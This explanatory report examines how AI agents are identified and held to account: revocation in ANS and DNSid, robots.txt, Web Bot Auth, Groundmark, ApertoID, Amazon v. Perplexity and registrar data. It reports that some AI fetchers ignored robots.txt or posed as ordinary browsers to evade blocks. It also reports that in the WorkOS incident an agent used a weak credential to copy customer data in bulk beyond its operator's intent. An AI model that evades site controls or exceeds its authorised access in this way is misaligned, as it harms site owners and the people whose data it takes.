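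Let's Encrypt is ahead of the schedule. Most of its certificates last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, and it will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Let's Encrypt has told its users that the default will fall to 64 days in 2027. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, is also reducing how long a domain check can be reused, from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. The longest a former owner could hold a valid certificate after losing the domain would then fall from 120 days to a little over 45.

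Since January 2026, anyone can choose a Let's Encrypt certificate that lasts 160 hours, just under a week. webhosting.today (2026) explains that the Forum's rules don't require such certificates to list where a client can check for revocation, and calls them "effectively self-revoking". For a client that never checks, the shorter lifetime cuts the longest exposure in the earlier example from 4,800 hours to 160. A client that does check may be worse off, because an authority must revoke a longer-lived certificate within 24 hours of learning that its key has leaked, but need not revoke a 160-hour one at all. A thief may then be able to use the key until the certificate expires.

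Short certificate lifetimes do not stop a malicious publisher. The fraudster's software can renew the certificate for supplier-billing.example every few days, as an honest publisher's would, as long as the fraudster keeps the domain and an authority will issue one.

### Revocation in ANS

Each agent registered with ANS has two certificates, and revoking one leaves the other valid. A public certificate authority revokes the ordinary TLS certificate under the rules above, and the private authority revokes the identity certificate. Under the April draft by Courtney and colleagues, the private authority has five minutes to make the revocation visible to clients that check for it. The registration authority also adds the revocation to the public log. In the draft's example, it then sends the publisher a list of DNS records to delete, but resolvers may keep cached copies of those records for another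 hour.

The identity certificate needs this quick method because the Forum's limits on lifetimes don't apply to it. The draft's sample registration lasts seven months.

The process is slower but more careful when a monitor finds that an agent's live records no longer match its log entry. Courtney and colleagues require several monitors to agree, and the registration authority must then confirm the mismatch itself before acting. At first, the authority only suppresses the agent by telling search services to drop it from their results, which it can reverse, unlike a revocation.

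This procedure makes it harder for a rival to get the supplier's agent removed with a false report. It also makes the decision slower, and the draft sets no time limit for it. The monitors have up to 24 hours to notice a changed DNS record, so the five-minute target covers only a small part of the delay.

Suppression also has no effect on a client that doesn't use those search services or check the log. If the purchasing agent already has the address and makes only the Bronze check, it will see a valid TLS certificate and carry on.

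Under the draft, an authority has the power to revoke but no clear reason to use it against the fraudster at supplier-billing.example. The draft doesn't list fraud as a ground for revocation, and the monitors check only for records that differ from the log.

### Revocation in DNSid

In DNSid, the supplier accountable for an agent revokes it by changing its state to "revoked" on the supplier's status service and recording the reason in the log. Before starting new dealings with an agent, a client must check with the status service that the agent is still active. Ihsanullah warns that DNS "is not a real-time revocation channel" and doesn't let clients rely on a cached record for this check. If the status service is down, the client must not treat the agent as verified.

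This works very well against someone who has stolen the agent's key, because the supplier signs the revocation with a separate key and the thief can't prevent it. The remaining delay is how long the client may reuse an earlier status answer. If the manufacturer sets this limit to five minutes, then with the assumed 48 hours to detect and 24 to decide, the longest exposure is 72 hours and five minutes.

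A supplier might hesitate, however, because revocation is permanent. The agent needs a new identity afterwards, and Ihsanullah leaves it to future specifications to decide how the agent could keep its old history. A supplier that isn't sure whether the key was stolen must either give up years of good records or wait for more evidence. ANS's suppression would suit this situation better because it can be reversed.

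If a hosting company turns dishonest while running an agent for which the supplier is accountable, the supplier can also use DNSid to revoke the agent without the company's help. But if the accountable party is the fraudster, the status service belongs to it and will keep reporting that the agent is active. Ihsanullah suggests that cautious clients could require a second signature from an authority they trust. That would bring back the kind of outside approval that DNSid otherwise avoids.

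### When a domain changes hands

Suppose the supplier sells supplier.example to an unrelated company. The buyer now controls the DNS records and website, but the supplier still has its old keys and certificates.

Under ANS, the registration authority must revoke the old registration once it detects the change. Detection could take months if the monitors miss the change and the buyer registers no agent of its own. Until the registration is revoked, the supplier can still present its identity certificate when it contacts other companies. An agent that checks only whether the private authority issued the certificate would believe it was dealing with supplier.example.

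DNSid has no procedure for transferring accountability between owners. The buyer can delete the old record or publish a new one with its own key, and Ihsanullah lets clients treat such a change as a new identity or as a warning sign. The buyer therefore can't pass off the supplier's history as its own. The same rule exposes a thief who takes over the domain, if clients check the log and are suspicious of identities with little history. Resolvers may return the old record until its TTL runs out, but if the buyer has switched off the status service, the client's status check should fail sooner.

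### Copies that survive a removal

The formula assumes that every copy is eventually refreshed, but some never are. For *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) collected 4,669 malicious Python package files and checked servers around the world that mirror PyPI. More than 72% of the malicious packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period after they were discovered. A developer who installed software from one of those mirrors could still get a malicious version that PyPI had already removed.

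A mirror that copies new files but ignores deletions never drops entries the registry has removed. The MCP Registry helps avoid this by marking entries as deleted instead of erasing them, but it can't make a marketplace act on the change.

The PyPI result may overstate the danger for MCP servers that run on their publishers' machines. A mirrored package contains the malicious code, while a registry entry contains only an address, which is harmless once the server is gone. But a malicious publisher will probably keep the server running, and clients that use the old entry will still connect to it. Servers that users install pose a further problem, because deleting the package from npm doesn't delete it from the computers that already have it.

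Federated search has the same weakness, because each search service decides how often to revisit a publisher's catalogue and whether to keep an old entry. In the AGNTCY directory, several organisations may hold a copy of the same record, and each would have to delete its copy.

### Using a registry only to say no

If the purchasing agent checked a registry before every payment, without caching the results, the registry's operator could withdraw trust from a malicious publisher almost as soon as it decided to. But if the agent also took the supplier's address from that registry, an attacker who broke into the registry could redirect payments from every client at once.

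The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the registry only a veto. Its agent would take the address from the supplier's own domain, check it against a saved key, and then ask the registry whether it had withdrawn the supplier's entry. An intruder at the registry could block payments or hide a warning but couldn't change where the money went. If the registry went offline, the agent could hold large payments until it came back.

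A veto from a registry like the official MCP Registry would catch little, because its maintainers remove only a few kinds of entry. A reviewed registry, or a warning list shared by companies in the packaging trade, would be more useful. How quickly either could act would still depend on the people deciding. A list that blocks a company on the first complaint protects buyers sooner, but it also lets a competitor cut off a supplier's income with a false complaint.

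### Replacing weakened cryptography

All these methods withdraw trust from one key or one publisher, and they rely on other signatures to do it. If a widely used signature algorithm is broken, an attacker might also be able to forge the revocation list. Publishers, authorities and clients would then all have to switch algorithms, and the switch would take as long as the slowest of them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used on the internet. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

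The statement does not specify an algorithm, so it is no evidence that any of the agent designs is weaker than another. But the statement makes it more urgent to know how quickly each design could switch algorithms.

#### Certificates

Short certificate lifetimes speed up the replacement of an old issuing method, and the ballot that introduced them lists this as one of its reasons. If authorities switched to a new method tomorrow, the last certificates issued with the old one would expire within 200 days. From 2029, this would take at most 47 days.

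Certificate authorities can't yet issue website certificates for post-quantum keys, however. The July 2026 version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules allows only RSA and ECDSA keys, so the Forum would have to change the rules first. Clients would also need new root certificates, which authorities use to vouch for all their other certificates and which can last 25 years. New roots arrive through software updates, so a poorly maintained purchasing agent might not get them.

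The Forum also requires authorities to have a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates at once and to test it every year. A discussion exercise is enough, and the test must not revoke any certificates in use. If somebody demonstrates an easy way to calculate private keys from public ones, an authority must revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods, so an authority can't tell from their statement whether this rule applies to any certificates it has issued.

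The web's last big change of this kind was slow. Browser makers stopped accepting certificates signed with the hash function SHA-1 in early 2017, twelve years after cryptographers published the first serious attack on it.

#### DNSSEC

Most DNS answers travel in a single small packet, and operators generally try to keep them under about 1,232 bytes. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, according to CircleID. The ECDSA signatures common in DNSSEC today are 64 bytes. Larger answers would force many queries onto slower connections and put more load on DNS servers.

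Verisign and others want DNSSEC to have one efficient algorithm for everyday use and a more conservative one in reserve. Verisign's *Preparing DNSSEC for the Post-Quantum Era* does not yet recommend an everyday algorithm. Its preferred reserve is SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions but has even larger signatures.

Verisign's engineers developed Merkle Tree Ladder mode to make SLH-DSA practical. The domain's owner arranges hashes of many records in a tree, much like the one in a transparency log, and signs a short summary of it. A resolver fetches the large signature once and then needs only a few hashes to check each record. Engineers at the IETF's November meeting weighed the method's smaller answers against its extra complexity. DNSSEC is thus further from a post-quantum replacement than certificates are. The agent designs that depend most on DNSSEC, such as Verisign's record types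 and Ranjbar's proposal, will have to wait for that replacement.

#### The agent designs

DNSid's records only link to public keys, so a larger key doesn't make the record larger. AID puts its optional key in the record, so a post-quantum key would add more than a kilobyte. DNSid does put a signature in its record, though, and Ihsanullah acknowledges that the size of post-quantum signatures remains an open problem.

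DNSid's stricter rules would cause more trouble. Each key service may offer only one current key, so a supplier couldn't publish old and new keys together while its customers updated their software. If the supplier replaces the key it uses to vouch for its agents, the June draft has no way to connect the new key to the old history. After a forced change of algorithm, clients might therefore treat every honest supplier as a newcomer. Ihsanullah leaves both matters to later specifications.

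ANS handles part of this better. Courtney and colleagues let a registration authority's old and new keys overlap and require software to support changes of algorithm. However, one key signs every summary of the log, and if an attacker could forge its signatures, clients could no longer rely on the log alone. The copies of those summaries on an independent public ledger would then be important because they would show what the log contained before the forgeries began.

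A central registry can organise the change more easily. The MCP Registry could announce a date after which publishers must log in with a new kind of key, and drop or flag the entries of those who didn't. Nobody has that power over thousands of self-publishers, although companies that make agent software could do much the same by refusing old signatures after a certain date. Either way, a deadline would cut off honest publishers who missed the announcement, along with those who no longer maintain their agents.

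## What robots.txt shows about voluntary rules, and what signed requests add

When an agent visits supplier.example, the supplier must also decide whether to trust the agent. The supplier wants to tell the agent what it may do and to know who sent it. Websites have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell visitors what they may do, but the file works only if visitors choose to obey it. Engineers are developing ways for agents to sign their requests so that websites can tell who sent them.

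### The robots.txt file

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, after crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, overwhelmed Koster's site. Search engines adopted it, though it had no formal standard for more than 20 years, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, an account by the protocol's defenders. The IETF published the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), in September 2022.

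The supplier would put a file like this at supplier.example/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /quotes/
Allow: /quotes/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler looks for a group of rules under its own name and otherwise follows the group marked with an asterisk. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should therefore stay off the whole site. Other crawlers should avoid /quotes/ but may read /quotes/help, because the longest matching rule applies. If the site has no robots.txt, crawlers may fetch anything. If the server fails when a crawler requests the file, the crawler should assume the whole site is off limits.

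The standard describes these as rules that crawlers are "requested to honor", and adds that they are not a form of access authorization. Anyone who reads the file can see that /quotes/ exists, and the web server will still send the pages under it to anyone who requests them. The supplier also can't tell from the file who is visiting. A crawler gives its name in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, and its operator can write anything there, including the name of an ordinary browser.

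### Whether an agent is a crawler

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to look up a price, and the agent opens one page under /quotes/. Nobody would object if a person opened the same page in a browser without reading robots.txt.

Several companies treat page visits that a user requests as the user's own. Google says its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt on these visits, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says the same of its own. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025 to say that the rules may not apply to pages ChatGPT opens at a user's request. Anthropic, by contrast, says it follows robots.txt for these visits too.

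The standard's text supports both sides. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which would include the purchasing agent, but its example is a search engine that follows links to build an index.

Publishers answer that an agent is a poor substitute for a reader because it doesn't look at advertisements and can open hundreds of pages to answer one question. The number of pages opened seems a better guide than who started the visit. An agent that pays one invoice puts no more load on the supplier's site than an employee would, while an agent that copies every price in the catalogue does what Koster wanted to limit, even if a person asked for it. The supplier can't make that distinction in robots.txt, where the rules depend on the visitor's name and the page.

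### How many crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites and checked the server logs to see how crawlers' behaviour changed. Over 40 days, they followed 130 bots that identified themselves and many that didn't. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched robots.txt at all. The sites all belonged to one university, so the mix of visitors may differ on a shop's website.

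Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, also tested crawlers on their own sites. Most of the AI crawlers run by large companies obeyed robots.txt, but most of the crawlers that fetched pages for AI assistants did not. An agent looking for a supplier is more like the assistants, so the large companies' good record is weak evidence of how agents will behave.

TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots for access, reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit gains customers if publishers think robots.txt has failed. The percentage can rise without any bot changing its behaviour, because a request that was allowed in December counts as a violation in April if the publisher has since forbidden that bot. The figures also count both secret scraping and visits that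 companies openly say are exempt from robots.txt.

Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking bots, ran a more direct test in August 2025. It registered new domains, used robots.txt to forbid all bots, and then asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites. Perplexity answered with details from the forbidden pages. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, others identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that these made three to six million requests a day across its network. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused visits made on users' behalf with crawling and had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic. ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt in the same test, so an assistant could comply and still be useful.

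### Preferences about AI

Robots.txt lets the supplier say which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what the crawler's operator may do with them. The supplier might want search engines to list its catalogue but not want AI companies to train models on it. If one company uses the same crawler for both purposes, the supplier has to accept both or neither.

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to add this distinction. Its drafts define a vocabulary of uses and a way to attach it to robots.txt or to a web server's replies. In a 2025 version, the supplier could refuse training with one extra line:

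```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The group missed its August 2025 deadline. Members disagreed about which uses to separate, especially about where search ends when a search engine answers questions with AI. The charter excludes technical enforcement, so a finished standard would still depend on crawler operators choosing to comply. The standard would also do little about the purchasing agent, which reads a price and places an order without training a model.

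### What courts have decided

In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the media company Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI, by ignoring robots.txt, broke the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. Publishers had hoped to use this argument. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't stop anyone from walking there. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright in the articles.

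#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents acting for users concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to identify the assistant in the User-Agent header, which would have let Amazon block it.

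Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then set it aside on 4 August.

The main question on appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared its Comet browser to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't act by itself, while Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) held that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The court reasoned that Perplexity's servers had only received screenshots from the user's computer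 and sent instructions back to it, which did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it break the law. The law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation.

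The decision covers only a preliminary injunction, two laws and one design. Smith left open whether a company could control its assistant so closely that the company itself gained entry, and whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent ran on a cloud company's servers and connected to supplier.example from there, the court's point that Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon would not apply, so another court could reach a different result.

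Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

#### Contracts and blocking

The August opinion notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon now relies on them. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law on 21 September. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

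Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

Amazon's approach suits a shop whose customers have accounts and have accepted its terms. The supplier could put similar terms in its contract with the manufacturer. They would be harder to enforce against a stranger's agent that reads the supplier's public pages, because the stranger may never have agreed to them. Amazon also blocked an agent that, by its own account, doesn't identify itself, which few small suppliers have the staff to do.

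### Signing a request with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets an honest agent prove which web address it belongs to, so that a site can recognise it on each visit. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, describe the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). An IETF working group adopted the draft as version 00 on 1 September 2026, according to the draft's history page (IETF, 2026). Adoption gives it more standing than most designs for agent discovery, which come from individual drafts.

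Sites now recognise bots mainly by the User-Agent header, which anyone can copy, or by network address. An agent on a rented cloud server shares its addresses with the cloud company's other customers and may inherit a bad reputation from a previous customer. A separate password for every site would be safer, but an agent can't arrange one with each site before its first visit.

With Web Bot Auth, the manufacturer's agent would identify itself to the supplier as follows.

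1. The manufacturer creates a private key for its agent. It publishes the matching public key in a file at manufacturer.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory.
2. The agent writes its request and signs parts of it. The signature must cover the name of the site it is visiting and the address where the site can find the key.
3. The supplier's server reads that address from the request. If it doesn't already have the key, it fetches the file over an encrypted connection and refuses to follow redirects.
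4. The server picks the right key from the file by its fingerprint, checks the signature, and checks that it hasn't expired.
5. The supplier applies its own policy to the address. It might let manufacturer.example see trade prices, limit it to ten requests a minute, or block it.

The signed request could look like this:

```
GET /quotes/boxes HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://manufacturer.example"
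Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472300;
    keyid="<fingerprint of the key>";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:<signature>:
```

The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they make the signature valid for five minutes. The agent has signed the items in brackets: the site's name, the type of request, the page, and the agent's own address.

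The supplier recognises the manufacturer by its address, not its key, so the manufacturer can replace its key without losing its reputation by publishing the new key beside the old one for a while. But the supplier's server has to record which address each key came from. Suppose the fraudster first visits under its own address, supplier-billing.example, and the server saves its key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but gives manufacturer.example as its address. A server that looked up the saved key by its fingerprint alone would accept the signature and attribute the request to the manufacturer. The manufacturer couldn't detect this, because nobody would have fetched its file. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and key together.

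#### Replayed requests and stolen keys

The agent in the example signs more than it has to. If it signed only the site's name and its own address, anyone who saw the request could attach the same signature to a request for any other page on supplier.example until the signature expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The fuller signature still doesn't protect the body of a request, which is where an order would be. An agent that places orders should add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests have no body and the fingerprint would slow down agents that send large bodies.

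Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals the manufacturer's key, the manufacturer can only remove it from the file and wait for each site's saved copy to expire. The draft's sample file lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours. A site must also keep the saved keys when it can't reach the file, since otherwise a short outage at manufacturer.example would make the manufacturer's agent unrecognisable everywhere.

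#### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at manufacturer.example signed the covered parts of the request. The supplier still doesn't know which company runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the manufacturer's staff approved the order. The fraudster can publish a key on their own domain and sign every request correctly. If the supplier blocks that domain, the fraudster can buy another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this; they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

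The signature also doesn't establish who asked for the visit. When an agent uses a browser that another company runs in the cloud, both can sign the request. The browser company's signature can then show that it passed on a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the company to act. Signing is also difficult for a browser such as Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Users could extract a private key shared by every copy, while sites could use a separate key for each copy to track individual people.

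The supplier learns even less from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. It can't refuse all unsigned visitors to its website without turning away human customers, so an agent posing as an ordinary browser can still get in. But the supplier could require signatures at agents.supplier.example, where it expects no human visitors.

Signatures would make robots.txt rules more precise, but crawlers could still ignore them. *Signature-Agent for Robot Exclusion Protocol*, a May 2025 draft, proposes a line in robots.txt that can identify a crawler by the domain where it publishes its keys. The supplier could then write a rule for a name that impostors can't simply copy, and check its logs to see whether the real crawler followed the rule.

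### Groundmark

Groundmark uses the same kind of signature but keeps the key in DNS. Noss and Jeftovic (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents*, describe it in a version 00 draft from May 2026, whose stated expiry date was 25 November. The manufacturer would publish two records for its agent:

```
_agentid.purchasing.manufacturer.example. 300 IN TXT
    "v=gm1; k=ed25519; p=<public key>"
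_agentclaim.purchasing.manufacturer.example. 300 IN TXT
    "v=gm1; claim=operator-verified;
     idsp=verify.example;
     ref=https://verify.example/a/<random code>;
     exp=2027-06-01"
```

The first record holds the agent's public key. The second points to an attestation, a signed statement in which an outside identity service confirms something about the operator. The supplier might accept any valid signature from an agent that asks for a price, but require an attestation before shipping goods on credit. If the identity service withdraws the attestation, the agent loses only that and keeps its key.

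The rules for signing are stricter than in Web Bot Auth. A signature must cover the type of request, the full address of the page and a fingerprint of any body, so a thief can't reuse it to change an order. The supplier must reject signatures more than 300 seconds old, and for risky transactions it should also require a number that the agent uses only once. Revocation is also faster, because caches should keep the records for no more than five minutes.

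Groundmark's drawback is that every lookup needs DNSSEC, which excludes the many publishers who haven't signed their DNS records. Web Bot Auth works on any domain with a website.

Noss and Jeftovic say that the system can establish accountability without a central registry, partly because registrars verify the people who register domains. This relies heavily on checks that often cover only an email address or telephone number. Any further verification would have to come from the outside attestation, which is optional. The draft explicitly allows anonymous agents, so a supplier that won't deal with them has to require an attestation and decide which identity services to trust. According to Domain Brief, Noss sees the requirement that these services disclose their methods as what sets Groundmark apart from its rivals.

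### ApertoID

Under both these designs, the supplier alone decides what to do when an agent claiming to come from the manufacturer fails the check. *ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026) would let the manufacturer publish instructions for that case. Version 01 of the draft is dated 9 August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027.

The model is email. Anyone can write a false sender's address on a message, so domain owners publish DNS records that tell mail servers how to recognise their real messages and what to do with the others. With ApertoID, the manufacturer would publish a similar policy for agents:

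```
_apertoid.manufacturer.example. 3600 IN TXT
    "v=APERTOID1; p=reject;
     rua=mailto:security@manufacturer.example"
```

With "reject", the manufacturer asks sites to refuse any agent that claims to act for it but fails the check. With "warn", sites should let the agent in and flag it, and with "none", they don't need to do anything. Ferro advises starting with "none" because a company may have forgotten to list some of its own agents. The last line gives an address for reports, so the manufacturer could learn that somebody was using its name.

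A second record, such as purchasing._apertoid.manufacturer.example, lists an approved agent with its web address and, preferably, its public key and an expiry date. The record alone shows only that the manufacturer has approved such an agent. An impostor could claim to be that agent, so the supplier needs the signatures described in a companion draft to tell the two apart.

The policy covers agents that use the manufacturer's name elsewhere. It doesn't let the supplier set rules for visitors to its own site, as robots.txt does. The fraudster can avoid the policy by sending an agent from manufacturer-orders.example, which has its own records that pass. A site may also ignore the instruction to reject, although it has a better reason to comply than a crawler has to obey robots.txt. Refusing an impostor protects the supplier from a false order, whereas a crawler's operator usually gives something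 up by staying away.

| | Web Bot Auth | Groundmark | ApertoID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key is | A file on the operator's domain | DNS | DNS, with signing in a companion draft |
| What it adds to the domain | Nothing | Optional statements from identity services | Instructions for handling impostors |
| Who decides what a visitor may do | The site | The site | The site, with advice from the domain the agent claims to represent |

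### Lists of approved agents

Most site owners will rely on a list that somebody else keeps rather than write a policy for every agent that visits. Cloudflare is well placed to keep that list because about a fifth of all websites use its network. In July 2025 it started to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It already had a list of verified bots, and in August it added a category of signed agents, which act for users and identify themselves with Web Bot Auth. Operators apply to Cloudflare to have their agents included.

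A blog post from that August, *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*, objected that an agent should not need one company's permission to use the open web. ChatGPT's agent was on the first list of signed agents, but a two-person company with an equally well-behaved agent would have to apply and wait. If the application failed, its agent could lose access to sites whose owners had never heard of it. Cloudflare also sells publishers a way to charge crawlers, so it has a financial interest in which visitors it lets through.

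Supporters reply that operators still publish their own keys. Any site can fetch the manufacturer's key from manufacturer.example and verify its agent without asking Cloudflare. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, June 2026 draft) extends this approach. An operator describes its agent in a file called a card, and anyone can publish a registry of agents' addresses, while the keys stay on the operators' own domains. A packaging association could publish a registry for its members, and the supplier could use that one, Cloudflare's or both.

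The reply answers the fear of impersonation or lock-in well. A list that contains only addresses can't give the manufacturer's identity to someone else, and the manufacturer keeps the same key if it drops one list and joins another. The reply answers the fear of exclusion less well, since most sites may still refuse an operator that proves its identity if their owners left Cloudflare's settings as they were. The effect of the lists depends heavily on how those settings treat a signed agent that nobody has listed. If sites admit it at a low request rate, a newcomer can build up a record under its own address, but if they block it, the newcomer needs approval before it can show that it behaves well.

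## Who can be held to account

On 30 October 2026 an employee at WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, noticed unusually heavy use of one of the company's systems. An AI agent had copied customers' contact details and summaries of sales calls in bulk through an internal tool. WorkOS published the first public notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November. It mentioned an AI-assisted hacking framework but named no operator.

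WorkOS learned who ran the agent only because a security researcher got in touch and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity tests and hadn't meant the agent to contact WorkOS. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher supplied request details, timestamps and other traces, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to the company's logs.

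CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* uses the incident to illustrate the gap that ANS and DNSid aim to fill. Neither system would probably have identified this agent, because agents with permission to use a service have a reason to prove who runs them, but an agent without permission can withhold its credentials. Ihsanullah accepts that a missing DNSid record doesn't show whether anyone is accountable.

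The WorkOS tool required a credential, but the agent got in with a weak, predictable one that was meant for developers' own machines and didn't show who ran the agent. If WorkOS had required a DNSid or ANS identity, the tool would have rejected an unidentified agent, but requiring a strong ordinary password would also have kept it out.

Identity schemes could help more with accidents like this one if honest operators sign everything their agents send, though a criminal would turn signing off. With a signed request in its logs, WorkOS could have looked up the signer's domain on 30 October instead of waiting several days for the researcher to write. Signing wouldn't have helped it notice the intrusion sooner, since the agent first got in on 25 October and no alarm went off. The signing would have to happen somewhere the agent couldn't avoid, such as a gateway that handles all its traffic.

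The researcher's own records were as useful as any credential. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published that same month by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations that test highly capable agents to keep evidence, contact affected parties and notify the government. The advice is voluntary, so the next victim may depend on the operator's goodwill as much as WorkOS did.

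### The links in the chain

To hold somebody to account, the manufacturer has to connect an action to a key, the key to a name, and the name to a person or organisation. That party must also owe a duty that somebody can enforce. If the supplier's agent gives the wrong account number, the chain might look like this:

```
signed message with the account number
  -> the agent's key
  -> invoicing.supplier.example
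  -> the supplier, a registered company
  -> its contract with the manufacturer
```

The link from action to key is weaker if the agents use only TLS. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so the manufacturer could have made up the recorded messages itself. A signature is better evidence because only the holder of the private key could have made it. Courtney and colleagues therefore use TLS to protect passing exchanges, and they sign records that others must check later. Courts accept ordinary logs, but a supplier can dispute them more easily than signed ones.

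The supplier can also say that a thief used its key. Under DNSid, revoking an agent doesn't cancel its earlier actions, but clients should be suspicious of anything it signed while the key may have been compromised, which makes the dates in the log very important. If the log disappears and nobody kept a copy, Ihsanullah requires clients that rely on the link between the agent and its accountable party to treat that link as unverified.

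The arrangements in this field take the manufacturer different distances along the chain.

| Arrangement | Whom or what it identifies | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card or Web Bot Auth | A domain | The domain's registrar |
| MCP Registry | A GitHub account or a domain | GitHub or the registrar |
| AGNTCY directory | An account at a login provider | The login provider |
| Anthropic's directory | A publisher that accepted Anthropic's terms | Anthropic |
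| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent in its employer's directory | The employer |
| ANS | A domain, and sometimes an organisation | The registration authority or the registrar |
| DNSid | The domain of the accountable party | The registrar |
| Groundmark with an attestation | An operator that an identity service has checked | The identity service |

None of these arrangements by itself obliges anyone to repay a stolen $50,000. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, a publisher owes its duties to Anthropic. To recover the money, the manufacturer still needs a contract with the publisher or a law that covers its loss.

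If a hosting company runs agents for thousands of customers under its own domain, DNSid makes the company accountable and leaves it to work out from its own records which customer was responsible. Victims can then easily find a company to hold to account, and the company has a reason to know its customers. ANS can record both the company that controls the domain and the customer, in separate fields, but neither field necessarily identifies who wrote the software.

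### From a domain to a person

Most of these chains lead to a domain, so accountability depends on what the registrar knows about the domain's owner. The 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement, ICANN's standard contract with registrars of generic domains such as .com, requires registrars to collect the owner's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Within 15 days of a registration, the registrar must check that these details are in a valid format and confirm that either the email address or the telephone number works, usually by sending a code.

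A fraudster can pass a domain registrar's checks with a false name, a real street address and a free email account. The registrar must act if it learns that the owner deliberately gave false details, but someone usually has to complain first. ICANN used to survey the accuracy of registration data, but it tested only whether the details were well formed and working. It planned to check whether they belonged to the owner too, but never did.

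The manufacturer usually can't see the details anyway. Registrars have hidden most personal data from public lookups since 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect. Under ICANN's current policy, a registrar must acknowledge a proper request for hidden data within two business days and normally answer it within 30 days, but it may refuse to disclose the data.

Some owners also use a proxy service, which registers the domain in its own name and lets the customer use it. DNSid ends its chain at the registered owner, which in these cases may be a company that knows nothing about the agent. Under ICANN's contract, though, a registered owner who lets someone else use a domain must accept liability for harm from its wrongful use, unless the owner identifies the user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of harm.

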